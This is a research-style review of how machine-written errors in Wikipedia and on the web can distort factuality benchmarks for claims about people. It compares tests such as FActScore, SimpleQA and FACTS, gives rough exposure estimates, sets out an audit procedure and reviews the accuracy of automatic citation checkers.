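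Huang and colleagues scored the results with several measures. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the French results.

| System | BLEU, human reference | BLEU, GPT-4o mini reference | BERTScore, human reference | BERTScore, GPT-4o mini reference |
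|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Meta) | 87.04 | 96.75 | 0.910 | 0.937 |
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| mT5 (Google) | 68.33 | 65.93 | 0.867 | 0.887 |

NLLB's BLEU score went from slightly below Helsinki-NLP's to more than seven points above it, although neither system's translations had changed. The worked example describes this kind of wrong ranking. But both systems' BERTScores rose by 0.027, and Helsinki-NLP stayed ahead. The reversal in BLEU may therefore be due more to NLLB and GPT-4o mini choosing the same words than to any difference in meaning.

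Most scores rose when the reference was machine-written, but mT5's BLEU score in French fell by 2.4 points. The gains also varied by language. For example, NLLB's BERTScore rose by 0.018 in Japanese and 0.072 in Spanish. NLLB scored much lower in Spanish than in French with human-written references but slightly higher with machine-written ones, so an evaluator could draw the wrong conclusion about which language it handles better.

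The exact BLEU figures may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues report in their text that mT5's score in German rose from 30.24 to 44.18, but their table gives 71.52 and 80.09. Scores near 90 are also unusually high for translations scored against human references. The general rise is more trustworthy because BERTScore also rises in every language.

A translation score may also rise because two machines prefer the same one of many correct translations, rather than because they share an error. In a biography test, that kind of agreement does no harm, because "She was born in Bergen" and "Her birthplace was Bergen" both support the same claim. The experiment shows that replacing human text with one model's text can favor other makers' systems unequally, but it does not provide a value for e.

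### Rewritten news articles

The second experiment changed the text given to the models but kept the same answer key. Huang and colleagues took articles from 2020 to 2024 on Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site run by the same foundation as Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote over 1,800 multiple-choice questions about them. Both models also rewrote the articles, following the instruction "Revise the following news". GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 then answered the questions from memory, with the whole article, or with the three passages a search program ranked most relevant.

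The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy, averaged over all five years, on the 1,857 questions it wrote. Only this part of the experiment included Gemini 3.

| What GPT-4o mini received | Original text | Rewritten by GPT-4o mini | Rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rewritten by Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | 86.6% | 87.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Whole article | 95.9% | 95.5% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

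GPT-4o mini's rewriting barely changed accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rewriting lowered it by about five points with retrieved passages and eight with the whole article, while Gemini 3's lowered it by only two or three. Gemini 1.5 Flash's versions also lowered accuracy on questions that Gemini had written, so the loss was not simply due to one company's model asking about details that the other company's model had treated as unimportant.

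The losses came largely from missing details. An article on debris from the International Space Station originally said that the station released a pallet of old batteries on 11 March 2021. The rewrite said only "March 2021", and the model chose the wrong day. Another rewrite left out the type of aircraft that helped rescue a ship's crew. In a third case, the original said that the French president had questioned how Ukraine could protect Kharkiv. The rewrite mentioned France and the United Kingdom together, and the model attributed the question to the wrong country.

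If a biography lost details like these, u would rise. Gemini 3's better result suggests that newer models may lose fewer details, but Huang and colleagues tested its versions on only one answering model.

The experiment understates how much a model depends on the text when it knows nothing about a subject. Without any article, GPT-4o mini answered 75% of the questions correctly, and 67% of those for 2024, although its training data ended in October 2023. Many questions were apparently easy to guess from the options, but a model can seldom guess an obscure person's birthplace without options to choose from.

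In some cases, poor retrieval lowered accuracy more than rewriting did. DeepSeek-V3 answered 86% of the same questions correctly from memory, but only 77% with passages from the original articles and 73% with passages rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash. A drop in accuracy after retrieval therefore does not by itself show that the retrieved text is machine-written or false.

Neither of Huang and colleagues' experiments scored claims about people. The experiments also changed the reference and the retrieved text separately, whereas a false sentence in Wikipedia can affect both. In the news experiment, a model misled by a rewritten article lost a point because the answer key was still correct. In a test that used the same article as its reference, the same answer would earn a point.

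The researchers also replaced or rewrote all the relevant text, but they estimate that language models have influenced only about 1% of the text in some Wikipedia subjects. If the effects shrank in proportion, NLLB's gain of 9.7 BLEU points would fall to about 0.1, and the eight-point loss from Gemini 1.5 Flash's rewriting would fall to about 0.08.

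## Which tests of claims about people are exposed, and how much?

The tests most at risk check claims about little-known people against recent articles or live web pages. Tests built on Wikipedia text from before 2023 are almost free of machine-written errors. By a rough estimate, such errors would make a test miss 0.1% to 0.3% of a model's false claims about long-famous people, and 0.4% to 6% of those about people whose Wikipedia articles date from 2025.

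### What makes a test exposed

A test's exposure depends mostly on the date of its reference. FActScore's April 2023 snapshot of Wikipedia contains very little machine-written text. Other tests use an answer key that stays the same after the developers write it, even if it contains errors. A live reference, such as a web search during the test, includes both the latest corrections and the latest errors.

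Exposure also depends on which people a test covers. An actor who was famous in 2015 already had an article before ChatGPT, so machine-written text can enter it only through later edits, which many readers will see. If somebody created Edda Korvald's article in 2025, a language model may have written all of it. Evaluators have a good reason to choose people like her, since older models cannot have seen her article in training, but avoiding that kind of contamination makes reference contamination more likely.

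Human checking helps only if the checkers use a source independent of the article. If three people all look up Korvald's false engineering prize on Wikipedia, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Short questions with fixed answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each. One question asks for the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. About 24% of the answers are people's names, and other questions ask for dates and places in people's lives.

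One annotator wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 questions, or 81%.

The two-website rule would keep Korvald's prize out of SimpleQA if only Wikipedia mentioned it, but not if the second annotator found the prize on a site that had copied it from Wikipedia. Every question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, but this cutoff didn't restrict which version of a page an annotator read. A sentence that a model added to an article in early 2024 could still have supplied an answer.

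Wei and colleagues estimated how many answers were wrong by having a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the annotator's answers as incorrect. Fifteen of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's, which left 28 questions with real problems, or about 3%. Some of these questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed about others. For example, Wikipedia and History.com gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

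Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They then checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicting sources, using the original links and several models that could search the web. They dropped 145 of these questions (12%) and corrected some of the other answers.

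That 12% is much higher than the original estimate of 3%, perhaps because Haas and colleagues had favored questions that leading models got wrong. A question can look hard only because the answer in the key is wrong and correct responses are marked as failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, and models fail all 20 as well as 98 of the other 980. If a developer keeps only the 118 failed questions, the share with wrong answers in the key rises from 2% to 17%.

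Choosing hard questions offers some protection against shared errors. If the answer key lists a false prize and every model repeats it, all the models appear to answer correctly, and the developer discards the question as too easy. But this works only for the models used in the selection, so if the question survived, a later model trained on the false article can still gain a point.

Google's newer tests depend more directly on Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them, two of which contain questions about people. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, such as one about the musician Kevin Abstract's hometown. The researchers chose the least common topics from a pool of questions that many users ask. A Wikipedia page must support every answer, because the researchers wanted to test facts that models had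 probably seen in training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to search, proposed the answers. The researchers then kept only the questions that none of five open models answered correctly. Three annotators checked each remaining answer, with instructions to search the wider web as well as Wikipedia and to reject the answer if reliable sources contradicted it or disagreed about it. Unlike SimpleQA's second annotator, they saw the proposed answer before they began. People who look for support for a given answer may be more likely to accept a false one.

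FACTS Search has 1,884 questions for models that can search the web. The researchers generated about 64% of them from Wikipedia text, and three annotators checked every answer with Google. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers who competed at the 1960 Olympics, so a single wrong year makes the answer wrong. If each year had a 2% chance of being wrong, the sum would have an almost 6% chance of being wrong.

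### Biographies checked on the web

Developers still use FActScore's prompts, but some no longer check the answers against its Wikipedia snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that combines these prompts with LongFact, a set of model-generated questions that ask for detailed answers about people, places and broader concepts. OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims in each answer, checks them by browsing the web, and marks each one true, false or unsure. SAFE, the automatic checker associated with LongFact, also uses web searches.

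Checking claims on the web solves one problem with FActScore. If Korvald wrote a textbook that her Wikipedia article omits, o3 can find the book in a library catalog and count the claim as true. But if the model under test can also browse, both models may open the same false page.

OpenAI measured error rates on the FActScore prompts of 1.0% to 5.7% across five models with browsing on, and 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models with browsing off. Most of the difference is presumably a real gain in accuracy, but shared errors would also lower the rates with browsing on, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

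OpenAI compared a similar grader's judgments with human judgments on claims from ChatGPT conversations, and the two agreed 75% of the time. Staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had. This supports using such graders in general, but it does not show how well they detect a false claim about an obscure person when several websites repeat it. The o3 model also graded its own biographies, so it may have accepted some of its own plausible guesses.

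xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), an announcement from Elon Musk's AI company, also reports results on FActScore's 500 biography prompts. The tested models could search the web, but xAI does not name the reference it used to check their claims. According to VentureBeat, the error rate fell from 9.89% for the earlier model to 2.97% for Grok 4.1. Without knowing the reference, outsiders cannot tell whether shared errors contributed to the drop.

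A person can also serve as the reference. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and checked their answers against his own knowledge. A false sentence in a Wikipedia article could still mislead the models, but he could recognize the error. The test covers only one person, so its scores may not hold for a footballer or a politician. Repeating it with hundreds of people would require their cooperation and exclude the dead.

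The table compares the tests. The last column is a judgment based on the factors above, not a measurement.

| Test | Reference | Date of reference | Human checking of the reference or verdicts | Exposure to machine-written errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, original version | English Wikipedia | April 2023 | Annotators compared claims with Wikipedia only | Very low |
| SimpleQA | Fixed answers, 81% with Wikipedia as a source | Published in 2024 | Two annotators answered independently, and a third checked a sample | Low |
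| SimpleQA Verified | Fixed answers from SimpleQA, some corrected | 2025 | The researchers reviewed conflicting sources | Low |
| FACTS Parametric | Fixed answers, all supported by Wikipedia | 2025 | Three annotators searched the wider web | Low to moderate |
| FACTS Search | Fixed answers, about 64% generated from Wikipedia | Published in 2025 | Three annotators used Google | Low to moderate |
| LongFact with SAFE | Search results | Day of the test | None in routine use | Moderate to high |
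| OpenAI's GPT-5 test | Web pages that o3 finds | 2025 | People checked a similar grader on other prompts | Moderate to high |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 test | Not stated | 2025 | Not stated | Unknown |
| MonperrusBench | The subject's own knowledge | February 2026 | The subject identified the errors | None through the reference |

Rerunning a test with a newer copy of Wikipedia can change its exposure. FActScore's rating applies only to its original snapshot, and the same test would be more exposed with a copy from 2026.

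### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Machine-written errors add to those that people have always made. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often one statement in English Wikipedia contradicts another. The estimate is a useful baseline because it includes errors from every cause, but it does not show whether people or machines wrote the conflicting statements.

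The researchers built CLAIRE, a program in which a language model searches Wikipedia for evidence against a given claim. The model reads the passages it finds and uses them to choose its next search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the claim is to contradict something else in Wikipedia, and a person checks the evidence.

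Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 atomic claims drawn at random from a November 2024 snapshot of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23 as contradictions, which is 3.3% of the 700 claims. With a sample this small, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.0%. The 3.3% is also a lower bound, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

One contradiction they found concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. The article on another architect, Oscar Niemeyer, said that Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year. If a model repeated the wrong age, FActScore's automatic checker would probably catch the error, because the checker retrieves passages only from Costa's page. But a developer who used the Niemeyer article to write a question about Costa's age would put the wrong answer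 in the key.

Such mistakes are often small. In a separate set of 331 contradictions collected by Semnani and colleagues, 55% involved numbers, and 23% were numerical differences of one unit, often in a date or year. A reader would hardly notice these, but a test of exact birth years with an answer key taken from the article would mark the correct answer as wrong.

The 3.3% is the share of statements that conflict with another statement in Wikipedia, not the share that are false. When two statements conflict, one of them is often true, which would put the share of false ones nearer half of 3.3%. But CLAIRE cannot detect a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. This is a serious limitation for little-known people, whom few other articles mention. If Korvald's prize appears only in her own article, the method would count it as consistent.

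The researchers also examined two older datasets based on Wikipedia, FEVEROUS (claims for programs to verify) and AmbigQA (questions and answers). They found that other Wikipedia text contradicted 7.3% of the FEVEROUS claims labeled as supported and 4.0% of the AmbigQA examples. A FEVEROUS claim can contain several facts, which may partly explain its higher rate. If each fact had a 3.3% chance of conflicting with another fact in Wikipedia, a claim with two facts would have about a 6.5% chance of containing a conflict.

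AmbigQA dates from 2020 and FEVEROUS from 2021, both before ChatGPT, so text written by language models cannot explain the contradictions in them. An evaluator who finds a similar rate of contradictions in a new test should not assume that machine-written text is the cause.

Errors in the reference, whatever their cause, matter more as models improve. In 2023, Wikipedia supported only 58% of ChatGPT's claims in the FActScore test, so a few mistakes in the reference made little difference. Three of the five models that OpenAI tested with browsing had error rates of about 2% or less. If a reference wrongly contradicts 1% of true claims, a model with a real error rate of 1% appears to have an error rate of about 2%.

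### Machine-written pages in search results

Replacing Wikipedia with a web search doesn't remove the risk, because much of the web is also machine-written. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran GPTZero on the pages that ChatGPT cited when it answered about 1,000 questions. The table shows the share of pages that GPTZero classified as entirely or partly machine-written.

| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
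|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of named things, places or people | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| General advice | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |

Typical comparison questions were about the best restaurants in San Francisco or the best streamers on Twitch, a video platform. Marketers most want chatbots to recommend their products in answer to questions like these, so they have a reason to publish many pages on these topics. The researchers left out purely factual questions, and no one has a comparable incentive to write about an obscure bridge engineer, so the share among pages about ordinary people could be much lower than 43%.

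The figures depend on GPTZero being accurate on these pages, which Druck and Smith did not test. GPTZero might wrongly flag polished marketing prose more often than news articles, but it also misses machine-written text. In the newspaper study described earlier, it flagged 78% of the articles that Pangram labeled machine-written and 2% of those Pangram labeled human. If those rates held for these pages, the true share in January would be about 48%.

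GPTZero's "mixed" category counted as machine-written, so a page with a few generated paragraphs counts the same as one that a model wrote entirely. The figures also do not show how many pages were wrong. Some pages counted as machine-written may be accurate reports that a language model tidied up, and human authors may have invented facts in the others.

The main experiment in *RAG Collapse* suggests how a false claim could spread through searches. Druck and Smith asked a model to answer a question from a set of web pages, turned its answer into an article, and added the article to the pages for the next round. They ran 1,528 of these simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In almost 80% of the simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time.

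The models were much more likely to cite articles based on their own answers. In one set of simulations, the chance that the model cited such an article was about 39%, compared with 9% for other machine-written pages and 7% for human-written ones. These articles answered the questions more directly, but the models were still more likely to cite them when the researchers compared pages of similar quality.

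When a model repeatedly uses its own text, answers about the best video games lose variety, but a false answer about a person could come to look established. Suppose a model invents Korvald's prize and somebody publishes its answer on a website. When the same model looks her up later, it may rely on that page, and so may a grader from the same family. Druck and Smith measured how models cite pages when answering questions, so it is uncertain whether models show the same preference when checking facts.

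### A rough estimate for two groups of people

To measure a test's exposure directly, researchers would identify the machine-written passages in the articles behind it, check them against independent sources, and count the false claims that also appear in the models' answers. None of the developers of the tests above reports doing this, so the estimate below combines the earlier prevalence figures with guesses about how often an article and a model's answer contain the same mistake.

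Suppose an evaluator tests a model on two groups, using a recent copy of English Wikipedia. One group consists of people who were famous long before ChatGPT, and the other of people whose articles date from 2025. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Language models wrote 1% of the text about the famous group. This is the approximate figure that Huang and colleagues found in some subjects for January 2025, but those subjects did not include biographies, and the share may have grown since.
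- Language models wrote between 4% and 20% of the text about the newer group. The low figure comes from new articles in August 2024, and the high one from Pangram's results for new articles and drafts in late 2025.
- When the tested model makes a false claim, a machine-written passage has a 10% to 30% chance of repeating it. The high figure comes from the worked example in the previous section. The low figure is a guess that allows for the many different mistakes a model can make in a biography.
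- The model's claims are 95% true for the famous group and 60% true for the newer one. These are also guesses. The second is slightly below the lowest figure that OpenAI measured on the FActScore prompts without browsing, which was about 62%.
- Machine-written and human-written passages support the model's true claims equally often.

The share of false claims that the test misses is the machine-written share multiplied by the chance of a repeated error. Multiplying this by the share of the model's claims that are false gives the points added to its score.

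| Group | Machine-written share | Chance of a repeated error | False claims hidden | Points added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long famous, low estimate | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Long famous, high estimate | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.015 |
| Articles from 2025, low estimate | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.16 |
| Articles from 2025, high estimate | 20% | 30% | 6% | 2.4 |

In a test the size of FActScore, with about 6,400 claims, the high estimate for the famous group is one claim. For the newer group, the range is about 10 to 154 claims, and only the higher figure would be large enough to stand out from chance variation.

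The number of points depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If 95% of its claims about the newer group were true, the high estimate would fall from 2.4 points to 0.3. The test would still miss 6% of the model's false claims, but the model would make far fewer of them.

Missing facts could cancel much of the gain. If machine-written passages omitted another 10% of the true claims the model makes, the high estimate for the newer group would fall to 1.2 points. For the famous group, the score would be about 0.08 points too low instead of slightly too high.

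The estimated machine-written share for the newer group could be too high, because editors delete some bad articles before an evaluator downloads a copy, or too low, because Pangram misses some machine-written text. The estimate also assumes that everyone in the group is equally likely to have a machine-written article. A sample with many minor footballers could have a much higher share if a few prolific users had written those biographies with a language model.

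Averages can also hide large errors in individual scores. Under the high assumptions, if the machine-written fifth of the text consisted of complete articles, the model's score would be 12 points too high for each person with a machine-written article and correct for everyone else.

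## How can an evaluator check and protect the reference?

An evaluator can best protect the reference by finding the sentences added after ChatGPT's release and checking them against their sources. Auditing the articles on 100 people can often show whether machine-written errors could explain the difference between two models' scores. Programs can do part of the checking, but they often give conflicting results and can make the same mistakes as the models under test.

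### Six protective measures

Each measure in the table removes some errors, but each also has a cost and can bias the test in a new way.

| Measure | What it fixes | What it costs | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a snapshot from before November 2022 | Excludes nearly all machine-written text | Later facts, corrections and people are missing | Penalizes models that know recent facts |
| Date each sentence from the revision history | Shows which sentences could be machine-written | Needs a program and some checking by hand | Makes reworded old sentences look new |
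| Drop passages that a detector flags | Quickly removes some machine-written text | Leaves much of it in place | Removes some human-written and translated text |
| Check the cited source instead of the article | Catches unsupported claims, whoever wrote them | Takes time, and many sources are unavailable | Favors people with free online coverage |
| Require two independent sources | Catches circular reporting and errors in a single source | Takes even longer | Favors famous people |
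| Add the verdict "cannot be determined" | Stops missing evidence from deciding a verdict | Turns the score into a range | Rewards claims that nobody can check, if the evaluator leaves them out |

An old snapshot can lower a model's score considerably because it can't confirm true claims about later events. If 90% of a model's claims are true and 5% of those true claims concern events after the snapshot, the model's score will be 4.5 points too low. A model with older training data makes fewer such claims and loses fewer points, so the test could rank it above a better, newer model. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out claims about events after the snapshot.

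An evaluator can keep a newer snapshot and use the revision history to check when a sentence was added. A program can find the version that introduced the sentence by repeatedly halving the list of versions. With 1,000 versions, this takes about ten comparisons if nobody removed the sentence and later restored it. The program might find that the false engineering prize first appeared in Edda Korvald's article in March 2024. A language model could have written the sentence by then, but the date doesn't prove that one did. The program should search for any mention of the prize, because the claim may be older than its current wording. If the sentence is a translation, the original may also be older.

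Dropping flagged passages is the weakest of the six measures, because detectors miss many paragraphs that a model added to a human-written article. It also removes more text about people whose articles are translations, which could distort comparisons between countries. Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the text against its sources, not as proof that a model wrote it.

Checking the cited newspaper profile would show that it does not mention the prize. But a program often cannot open the cited source. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes a trial with 300 English Wikipedia edits from December 2025 that were tagged as adding a citation. The program could not evaluate almost half of the citations. Some had no web address, many websites blocked the program, and others had a paywall or did not display the full text. A person could find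 some of these sources in a library.

Many sentences also have no citation to check. Walden and colleagues could not trace most claims in the opening sections of biographies to a source because the supporting sentences further down had no citations. Some openings gave dates and places of birth or death that appeared nowhere else in the article.

Sources can also become unreliable after an editor cites them. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026), editors took a median of 2,720 days, or more than seven years, to correct citations to retracted papers in the life sciences, and 228 days in the physical sciences. These delays matter most for biographies of researchers.

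A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Two newspapers that printed the same press release count as one source. Dates can help establish independence, because a book published before a claim appeared on Wikipedia cannot have copied it from there. For little-known people, an independent second source may not exist, and then the evaluator needs the verdict "cannot be determined".

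If a model makes 100 claims, and the evaluator confirms 70, disproves 10 and can't decide on 20, the model's true precision is between 70% and 90%. If the evaluator leaves out the undecided claims, the score is 87.5%, and a model can raise its score by replacing false claims with ones that nobody can check. Publishing the range, or at least the number of undecided claims, removes this advantage.

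### An audit of 100 people

An evaluator comparing two models could carry out an audit in five steps:

1. Draw 100 people at random from the test and collect both models' biographies of them.
2. For each claim that the test accepted, find the supporting sentence in the article and the date somebody added it.
3. Open the source cited for every sentence added since November 2022, and for a random selection of older ones. The person checking should not know a sentence's age or which model made the claim.
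4. Record whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it, does not mention it, does not exist or is unavailable.
5. Score both models again without the doubtful claims.

A false sentence can also make the test reject a true claim, so the auditor should treat sentences that contradict a model's claims in the same way.

Random sampling matters because people tend to choose what they check. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* and found that the reviewers checked only some citations and differed in which ones they chose. An auditor who picks suspicious articles will overestimate how common errors are. The older sentences provide a baseline error rate, since people also miscite sources.

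The auditor also needs a rule for claims that a source supports only in part. In the Wikimedia trial, the first 50 claims averaged 4.5 parts each. One sentence said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source could confirm the label without giving the year.

The researcher judged 51 of the claims by hand. The source fully supported about 30%, partly supported about 25% and did not support about 25%, while the rest had foreign-language or inaccessible sources. Counting partial support as failure would double the failure rate to about 50%. These claims came from editors with fewer than ten edits, so the rates probably don't apply to Wikipedia as a whole. Splitting sentences into atomic claims removes much of the ambiguity about partial support.

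*CiteAudit* (2026) checked whether cited works existed by searching scholarly databases, publishers' websites and library collections, then comparing the title, authors, year and other details. It labeled a citation as invented if no record matched or if important details conflicted. The auditor can follow the same procedure for academic papers, but an old local newspaper may have no online record, so the auditor should mark such a source as undetermined.

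To count shared errors, the auditor also has to look for other evidence about each doubtful claim, since it may still be true.

### What 3 failures in 100 can show

Suppose an article fails the audit if at least one accepted claim depends on a newer sentence that its source does not support. If 3 of the 100 articles fail, the best estimate for all the articles in the test is 3%, but another sample of 100 might contain one failure or seven. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true share:

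[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.03), n is the sample size (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.0% to 8.5%. The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative shares.

This range describes articles, so it can't be compared directly with a two-point gap between the models' scores. The effect on the gap also depends on how many claims in each failed article favor one model. Each biography in the FActScore test contained about 35 claims. If model A gets undeserved credit for one claim per failed article and model B gets none, then even if 8.5% of articles fail, the errors add only about 0.24 percentage points to A's lead, which is too little to explain a two-point gap.

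The conclusion changes if a language model wrote the entire text of the failed articles. If 8.5% of articles failed, the errors could explain the whole gap if A gained about eight more claims than B in each failed article. At a 3% failure rate, A would need to gain about 23 more. At 1%, even a gain on all 35 claims would not be enough. The evaluator therefore has to rescore the models, because the failure count alone can't show whether the errors explain the gap.

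Suppose models A and B each made 3,500 claims about the 100 people. The test accepted 2,800 of A's claims and 2,730 of B's, and the three failed articles account for 70 of A's accepted claims and 10 of B's.

| Treatment of doubtful claims | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 80.0% | 78.0% | 2.0 points |
| Leave them out | 79.6% | 77.9% | 1.7 points |
| Count them as wrong | 78.0% | 77.7% | 0.3 points |

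Leaving out accepted claims always lowers a score slightly, because the rejected ones remain. If all of A's doubtful claims are false and all of B's are true, both models score 78.0%. If all of A's are true and all of B's are false, A leads by 2.3 points. The audit shows that A did at least as well as B on these people, but not that it did better. Checking the 80 doubtful claims against other sources would narrow the range between these two results.

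The range covers only the uncertainty about those claims. Testing a different set of people could also change the gap by a point or more.

Auditing four times as many articles roughly halves the width of the interval for the true share of failures. With 12 failures among 400 articles, the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. Even with no failures among 100 articles, the true share could be as high as 3.7%.

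Evaluators who use the people from FActScore can avoid some of this work. Walden and colleagues included all of these people in their 1,485 biographies and published verdicts on almost 100,000 cited claims, along with the evidence. GPT-4o mini made those verdicts, so an auditor should recheck any that matter. In a trial with 160 claims, human annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

### How accurate are automatic checkers?

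Checking a citation means checking that the source exists and that it supports the claim, and a program that does one may not do the other. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a program that determines whether a cited work exists and whether the citation gives its details correctly. It was right 88.9% of the time on physics citations held back for testing. But a program of this kind would accept the citation for Korvald's prize, because the newspaper profile is real.

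When judging whether a passage supports a claim, some language models agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a DeepSeek model labeled 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations. The model agreed with one annotator on 91% of the pairs and with the other on 89%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that the model had called fully supported. They disagreed with the model more often about partial support.

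*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares models' judgments of claims from AI search answers with those of two annotators. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first annotator on 90% of the claims and with the second on 95%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 82% and 94%. The 82% was partly due to 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported but the first annotator accepted. GPT-5.2 appears to have applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

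The choice of checker can change the result severalfold. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
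| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The researchers then ran the same checkers on answers from AI systems that summarize scientific papers. On the same answers, the share of all citations rejected as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18% depending on the checker, even though DeBERTa-NLI had rejected 75% of the good citations in the first test. A checker's error rate on one collection can therefore be a badly wrong estimate of its error rate on another.

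In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) found the same problem with eight scoring programs. They measured how often each program scored a supported claim higher than an unsupported one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. One program did this 90% of the time on short answers but only 53% on a set of long ones. A program built for checking claims was more stable, at 88% and 85%, but none of the eight was among the best on every dataset.

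Even a fairly accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when bad citations are rare. Alaexis, in *AI Source Verification*, reports that the Wikipedia editors' tool catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. In the developer's tests, between one in 20 and one in 50 references had a real problem. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, only about 9% to 20% of the tool's flags would be correct. An auditor can use such a tool to choose what to read, but should not delete sentences based on its flags alone.

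Goo and colleagues propose a way to control how many bad citations slip through. An evaluator first collects unsupported citations that people have labeled, runs the checker on them and sorts its scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position k, where

k = (number of examples + 1) × target detection rate, rounded up

With 50 examples and a target of 90%, k is 46, so the evaluator flags every citation that scores no higher than the 46th example. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations if they are similar to the examples. Examples from scientific papers might not work for biographies, and the method does not limit false alarms.

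The tested model's citations are a useful starting point, but somebody still has to compare each cited source with the claim. Wu and colleagues (2025), as reported in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), found that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker can accept Korvald's prize for the same reason the tested model mentions it, for instance because both trained on the same article. The risk is greatest when the checker has to answer from memory. Kim and colleagues tested this extreme case by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This judge's errors raised the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked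 their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. An old checker may therefore hide the progress of newer models.

Giving the checker the relevant text reduces its dependence on memory. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which the best setup scored 0.90 with selected evidence and 0.27 without it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each verdict. For an audit, the evidence should be the original source, because Korvald's Wikipedia article contains the false prize.

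Using several checkers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to fail on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one item if their errors had been independent.

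Choosing judge models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, the difference between two systems looked statistically significant when every judge's vote counted as independent evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automatic judge.

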